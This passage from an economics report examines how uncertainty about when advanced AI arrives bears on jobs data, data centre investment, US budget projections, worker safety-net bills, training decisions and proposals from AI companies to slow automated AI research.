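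The sample is also a problem. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey, which took about eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the participants as "leading economists", but only two of the 69 came from the Nobel laureates and other famous economists it had tried to recruit. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference, but it can't correct for any unusual opinions among people willing to spend a day on the subject.

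In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of June and July 2026, the median expert on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel predicted that growth in advanced economies would reach 5% in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, and gave a one-in-ten chance that it would reach at least 10%. Poorer countries would gain little, with growth near 6%, compared with 4.4% in 2025. Some panelists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close the usual route out of poverty.

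Karger and colleagues also found that economists disagree about the long run mostly because they have different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than of how soon it would arrive. If that is right, most of the disagreement about growth would remain even if economists knew that AGI was coming in 2030.

### Jobs since ChatGPT

The most detailed employment evidence comes from the records of ADP, a large American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to track 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month at the same firms until June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do and compares employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

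Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so AI has not caused widespread job losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). That gap was 15% in July 2025. Employers are hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay has not adjusted.

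Employment in the two groups has diverged, but the comparison can't prove that AI is the reason. It had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues take education into account, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. AI still seems a likely contributor, because the declines are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them, and the gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked.

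Evidence from other studies is mixed. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, notes that researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. Karger and colleagues cite research showing that employment in the most exposed American sectors has lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there have not fallen. A Danish study they cite is the hardest to reconcile with the AI explanation. Young people's employment fell in Denmark too, but the decline had little connection with whether their employers had adopted AI. This comparison isn't decisive either, because companies choose whether to adopt AI, and a company that expects AI to improve may stop hiring before adopting it.

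Customer service is an obvious place to look for effects on jobs, because chatbots can do much of the work. In the ADP data, according to SIEPR, employment of older customer service representatives has stayed fairly stable or grown since ChatGPT came out, unlike employment of the youngest. If companies were replacing whole call centres with chatbots, they would presumably need fewer people of every age, so it looks more like they are hiring less. But one occupation can't show what is happening to employment overall.

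### Whether the data favour an early date

National productivity figures would capture gains that job counts miss, but they are too noisy to reveal small ones. Suppose productivity growth normally varies by about one percentage point from year to year. We would then need about eight years of data to be reasonably sure that AI had added 0.7 points a year, and about 800 years to detect Acemoglu's 0.07. For comparison, the information technology boom of the late 1990s added about 0.6 points. Productivity growth as fast as GATE predicts would be obvious within a year or two, so its absence is evidence against GATE's default version, but not against AGI by 2030.

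The employment data don't yet favour an early date over a late one. One would expect a 19% gap for young workers early in a rapid wave of automation, but a useful technology that never became general could also produce it by taking over routine junior work. Stable pay isn't much reassurance, because wages in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario also rise before they collapse. An automated AI researcher might also have no effect on payrolls outside a few companies in its first months.

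Over the next few years, rising dismissals of experienced workers in exposed occupations, together with falling pay and growing output, would suggest that AI was replacing whole jobs rather than just the tasks companies once gave to beginners. If the gap remained confined to people in their early twenties while models kept improving, that would support the view that weak links strongly limit AI's economic effects. Even then, employment data alone couldn't show whether the models lacked the ability or companies were slow to use it.

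## How governments, companies and workers plan for automation when the date is disputed

Companies are building data centres, governments are writing budgets and workers are choosing careers without knowing when AI will be able to do more of the work. Few name a date, but their decisions imply one. A company that borrows to buy chips is betting that it will have enough customers before the chips become obsolete, and a student who starts a three-year course is betting that employers will still want the skill when it ends.

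### Data centres that have to pay in time

The largest bets are on data centres. Analysts at TrendForce forecast that nine American and Chinese cloud companies will make $957 billion of capital investments in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) says such spending will take nearly all the cash that the largest cloud companies' operations bring in during 2026. A London research firm projects a $600 billion funding gap, which the companies would presumably have to fill by borrowing or selling shares.

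By a rough calculation, if customers arrive two years late, which is a small error by the standards of AI forecasting, the investment has to earn nearly twice as much a year. Suppose all $957 billion goes into equipment that lasts five years, and investors want a 10% annual return. The equipment then has to earn about $250 billion a year after running costs. With a two-year delay, it has only three years to earn the money and needs about $465 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion in July. That comparison overstates the shortfall in some ways, because buildings last much longer than chips and cloud companies have many other customers.

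A data centre can pay for itself without AGI if there is enough demand for whatever models exist. Investors who expect AGI in 2050 could therefore still make money on today's chips. The danger is greatest for companies that borrow on the assumption of very fast growth. In a summary of a workshop on AI, IMF staff warn that heavy borrowing combined with equipment that quickly becomes obsolete makes it hard for banks to judge the risk of their loans (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*).

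### Junior staff and reorganised work

Hiring a junior is also a long-term investment. Suppose a beginner needs five years to become a useful senior. If there is a 2% chance each year that AI makes the senior's skill unnecessary, the chance that the company will still need that skill after five years is about 90%. At 10% a year the chance is about 60%, and at 20% it is about a third. An employer who expects AI to take over the profession soon has a good reason to hire fewer beginners, even if AI can't yet do the senior's job. This might explain part of the weak hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI.

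If many employers train fewer juniors and AI comes late, they will run short of experienced staff, whom they cannot train in a few months. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, explain that each company tends to train too few people because workers often change employers, so some of the benefit goes to a competitor. Until now this mattered less, because juniors did useful routine work while they learned. If AI takes over that work, training them becomes the only reason to employ them. Dynan and colleagues suggest that governments could then encourage or subsidise cooperation among employers.

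Companies that reorganise their work around AI can also move too early or too late. Even the best models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so a company that moves too early may dismiss staff it still needs to find and fix the models' mistakes. Waiting also saves money because the tools keep getting cheaper. Barhoumi and colleagues cite falls of more than 99% in the price of using some leading models. But a company that waits for a perfect model may then need years to change its procedures, as factory owners did with electricity. A company can limit both risks by moving one department at a time and keeping people who understand the work, though it will save less money at first.

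### What official budgets assume

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget projections for the US Congress, assumes that AI will have a very small effect on the economy for at least a decade. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* notes that AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the CBO's forecast. The CBO expects the economy to grow by 1.8% a year, compared with 3.0% in the administration's forecast. It also expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036 (CBO, 2026).

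An extra 0.1 points a year adds up to about 1% over a decade. This is close to Acemoglu's estimate and far below any forecast in which AI does most office work by 2030. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, would assume a larger effect, but Columbia Gorge News quotes him as saying, "I don't think anybody can know" the real number.

Dynan and colleagues calculated what faster growth would do to federal debt over 30 years if Congress changed nothing.

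| Scenario | Extra productivity growth from AI | Debt after 30 years, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| CBO projection | 0.1 points a year in the first decade | 175% |
| Everyone's income rises in proportion | A further 0.5 points a year | 136% |
| The richest fifth get all the gains, from both wages and capital | A further 1 point a year | 81% |
| The richest fifth get all the gains, from capital alone, and many people lose their jobs | A further 1 point a year | 126% |

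The last two rows have the same growth but differ by 45% of GDP, mainly because the United States taxes capital more lightly than wages. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government collects about 26% of the extra income if the richest fifth earn it from a normal mix of work and capital, but only 15% if it all comes from capital. A treasury therefore has to forecast who will receive the gains as well as when.

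The improvement in the second row may also be overstated. Debt falls by 39 points, but 30 of those come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For example, pensions already being paid rise with prices, not wages. Politicians have usually kept most other spending roughly stable as a share of GDP, and might well do so again. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper, reaches a similar conclusion over a shorter period. A very large productivity gain could cut the deficit by about 5% of GDP by 2036, but longer lives, displaced workers, higher interest rates and other effects could offset more than half of that.

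The economy changes gradually in these scenarios, so they are little help in predicting what would happen if AI could do most office work by 2030. Income tax receipts might then fall before the government had agreed on a replacement. Barhoumi and colleagues think countries that mostly buy AI services from abroad would suffer most, because the profits would be made in other countries. They advise governments to tax individuals' capital income more effectively and to avoid blunt "robot taxes". A tax on machines discourages useful investment, and officials would have to decide what counts as a robot.

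### Help for workers: what exists and what Congress is considering

American workers who lose their jobs to technology have less help available than some workers who lost theirs to foreign trade had five years ago. The Trade Adjustment Assistance programme began helping the trade group in 1962, and it later included wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over. If such a worker had earned $48,000 and found a new job at $40,000, the government paid half the difference, $4,000 a year, for up to two years. Congress let the programme lapse, and people who lost their jobs after June 2022 can't get it.

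Studies that Dynan and colleagues cite found that wage insurance helped people return to work sooner without noticeably reducing their long-run earnings. Extending it to job losses caused by AI is difficult in practice because it is hard to prove that AI caused a particular loss. Covering everyone who loses a job would be simpler but more expensive. A compromise would be to cover workers in mass layoffs and declining occupations, whatever the cause.

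The evidence on retraining is mixed. The best results come from programmes that screen applicants, teach skills that local employers need and help with the job search. Training and other support under Trade Adjustment Assistance raised annual earnings for several years, but the gain had faded by the end of a decade. One explanation is that technology kept changing what employers wanted. As a share of GDP, the United States spends less than a fifth as much on training and employment services as the average advanced economy.

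In October, CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* described several new bills, many of them for training. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) covers a proposal by Senator Ron Wyden. Two other proposals would tax the AI industry, according to *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Senator Mark Kelly's office, and *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Representative Greg Casar's office.

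| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Regular unemployment insurance | Pays benefits for up to 26 weeks | In force |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | Retraining, and wage insurance for older workers | Lapsed in 2022 |
| Wyden's bill | Benefits for 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5% | Introduced in October 2026 |
| Kelly's bill | Taxes big technology companies to pay for training and a stronger safety net | Introduced by September 2026 |
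| Casar's bill | Taxes AI companies to pay for public jobs | Introduced in August 2026 |

Casar's tax would apply to an AI company's revenue or to the value of the tokens it sells, whichever is higher. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. If a company used a freely available model to cut its workforce costs, that company would pay the tax instead. The jobs would be in areas such as housing, infrastructure and care. Dynan and colleagues think care work is more suitable than construction for a large programme, because building now needs more skilled labour and equipment than it did in the 1930s.

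Larger proposals depend even more on timing. A basic income of $15,000 a year for everyone would cost more than $5 trillion, which is about 16% of GDP today and nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. If AI doubled the size of the economy, the same payment would cost about 8% of GDP. A government could more easily afford a basic income after that growth than in the first years of job losses, when people would need it most.

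Another proposal is for the government to buy shares in companies and hold them in a public fund. The fund would help most if it bought early, before AI's success had pushed up share prices. If AI disappointed, the public would share the losses. Dynan and colleagues point out that a later government would find it harder to give the shares away than to cut a tax.

### A worker choosing a course

A worker can estimate how much the date matters with a simple calculation. All the figures here are invented. A course costs 40,000 and raises pay by 6,000 a year. The worker discounts future income by 3% a year, and h is the yearly chance that AI removes the gain. The value of the course over a long career is then:

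value = 6,000 / (0.03 + h)

The extra income would be worth 200,000 if AI could never end it. The chance each year that AI will end it works like a higher discount rate.

| Yearly chance, h | Median time until AI removes the gain | Value of the course | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 120,000 | +80,000 |
| 10% | 7 years | 46,000 | +6,000 |
| 12% | Nearly 6 years | 40,000 | 0 |
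| 20% | 3.5 years | 26,000 | −14,000 |

The course breaks even if the chance of losing the gain is 12% a year, so it is worth taking for a worker who expects the gain to last more than about six years. For someone with only 20 years left to work, the break-even chance falls to about 11%. The course could also fail to pay off without a dramatic advance in AI. If the gain shrank steadily to nothing over ten years, as it might in an ordinary changing job market, the course would be worth only about 27,000.

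Workers who don't know which forecast to believe do better to average the value of training under each forecast than to average the forecasts themselves. Suppose a worker thinks 2% and 20% are equally likely to be the right value of h. At the average, 11%, the course is worth 43,000, barely more than it costs. But it is worth 120,000 at 2% and 26,000 at 20%, so its expected value is 73,000. Skills that pay off for decades if AI arrives late can be worth learning even when there is a good chance it will arrive early.

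A worker who skips the course because AI seems imminent loses 80,000 if it isn't, while one who takes the course and is overtaken by AI loses 14,000. On these numbers, the worker should skip the course only if at least 85% sure that the high-risk case is true. This reasoning is weaker for someone who has to borrow the money, because the debt would remain when the extra pay disappeared. A shorter course is safer. One that cost 10,000 and raised pay by 3,000 a year would break even at a 27% yearly chance of AI ending the extra pay.

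The right value of h depends on the occupation and isn't the same as the chance of AGI. AI could make one skill worthless years before it matches people at everything, while a licensing law could protect another skill for years afterwards. For a student choosing a profession, it also matters which part of the job AI takes over, not just whether AI will affect it. Barhoumi and colleagues describe research by Autor and Thompson on this point. Satellite navigation took over the expert part of driving a taxi, which was knowing the streets, so more people could do the job and pay stagnated or fell. Proofreading software took over the simpler part of an editor's work, which tends to leave fewer but better-paid jobs.

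### Planning for several dates at once

The economist Anton Korinek recommends that governments plan for several scenarios instead of choosing a date. In December 2023, he gave three scenarios a chance of more than 10% each. In the fastest, AGI arrives within five years, a period that has two years left. He advised policymakers to test how their economic and financial rules would work in each scenario, and to reform any that would fail. His *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future* gave the US Senate similar advice.

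The IMF tried this method with Korinek's research group in December 2025. About 50 participants considered two five-year scenarios, one in which AI spreads slowly and unevenly and one in which it spreads rapidly. They worked out what would happen if policies stayed the same, then discussed what governments could do. They concluded that no single forecast was reliable enough to serve as a baseline.

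However, both scenarios assumed that AI could do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s. The exercise therefore tested policies against slow adoption of AI but not against slow progress in developing it, which the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects. CFG's *The future of AI* covers more possibilities, with five scenarios ranging from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion.

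Some measures are useful in all of these scenarios. Equitable Growth, a Washington research centre, argues that the economy needs stronger unemployment insurance however the labour market changes, because people with some income can afford to look for a suitable job or retrain. Dynan and colleagues suggest restarting a modern form of adjustment assistance on a small scale, since trade and older technologies will keep displacing workers even if AI does not. A programme that already has staff and rules can also grow much faster than one that is only planned. Better data on how companies use AI would also help and would cost little.

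Mowshowitz, who takes the possibility of superintelligence in 2027 very seriously, says a plan is bad if it assumes there is more time than that, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. He has seen no plan that would make superintelligence in 2027 likely to go well.

### Measures that wait for a signal

Governments can also pass laws now that take effect only when an indicator reaches a set level. Wyden's longer benefits would work this way, and Casar's tax rate would rise with unemployment. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills, 2025) proposes an index of job disruption that would trigger a tax on company shares. Dynan and colleagues suggest that the government could start buying shares for the public when capital's share of national income passes a threshold.

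The indicator has to measure the problem it is meant to detect. The CBO expects unemployment of 4.2% in 2032. In Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario, AI eventually raises unemployment by only 2 points, to a little over 6%. That would never trigger Wyden's 52 weeks of benefits, even though another 4% of adults would have left the labour force. People who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed. An indicator based on the share of adults with jobs would reflect their departure, though it would need adjusting for an ageing population.

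An unemployment trigger would work better if AI's effects came during a recession. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of recessions. If so, several years of stable employment would be little reassurance, because employers might be delaying cuts until sales fell.

Other indicators could give an earlier warning. In *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) lists the first symptoms of an economic take-off as money, chips, talent and energy flowing into AI, and rapid advances in what it can do. Later symptoms include rapid progress in other sciences, falling pay for mental work and then fast economic growth. The early symptoms are already present, and AI's results in mathematics arguably count as a later one. But heavy investment would also be an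 early symptom of a bubble, so it is a better reason to prepare a programme than to start funding it.

### Acting early or waiting

The best argument against large new programmes is that earlier ones often disappointed. Solon and Gramm, writing for the Hudson Institute, say that past efforts to help workers through such transitions did little for them and raised costs for everyone else. They also fear that a larger safety net could leave millions of people idle. The evidence on retraining is mixed, which gives some support to their claim about past efforts. But the claim is too sweeping, because well-designed programmes have produced lasting gains.

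Early action could also make countries poorer if it discouraged them from using AI. *Getting Korea's Narrative Right* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that South Korea should help its industries adopt AI instead of preparing for the end of human work. This advice is sensible if AI remains a tool that makes workers more productive, but riskier if AI replaces them. Even then, a country would need productive industries to pay for its safety net.

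*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from Equitable Growth, argues for helping workers now, even though the pace of job losses is uncertain. Governments are slow to notice economic changes and to agree on a response. When competition from China destroyed many American factory jobs, much of the policy debate came only after the damage was entrenched. Dynan and colleagues add that if AI makes a small group of owners much richer, waiting for proof could give those owners enough political power to block higher taxes.

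The case for acting early is strong for measures that are cheap, easy to reverse or useful anyway, and weak for those that make sense only if AGI is close. If AGI came late, a small wage-insurance scheme would have cost little, but abolishing payroll taxes or promising everyone a basic income would have been an expensive mistake. Unlike the worker in the training example, a company with large debts can lose more by acting too early than too late, because building too early could bankrupt it, while building too late might only lose it some customers.

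### How policy can change the date

Governments and companies can also delay AI's arrival. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They said that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that on 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace.

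The proposals became more specific on 30 November. Dario Amodei suggested that Congress require independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). He would also let the government block training or releases. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and would require companies to prove their safeguards before passing each threshold.

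Amodei's pause would change the dates only modestly. If it took four more generations of models to reach a superhuman AI researcher, the pause would add 8 to 12 months, or less if companies used the time for testing they would have done anyway. OpenAI's limits could cause a much longer delay if no company could prove its safeguards work.

These are still proposals. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also thinks the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. But even a modest chance of a slowdown affects other plans, because investors in data centres would wait longer for their returns and workers would have more time to benefit from their training.

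A slowdown would also make forecasts harder to judge. Lifland and colleagues assumed no deliberate slowdown, so if companies do slow down and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, no one will be able to show whether the forecast was right.
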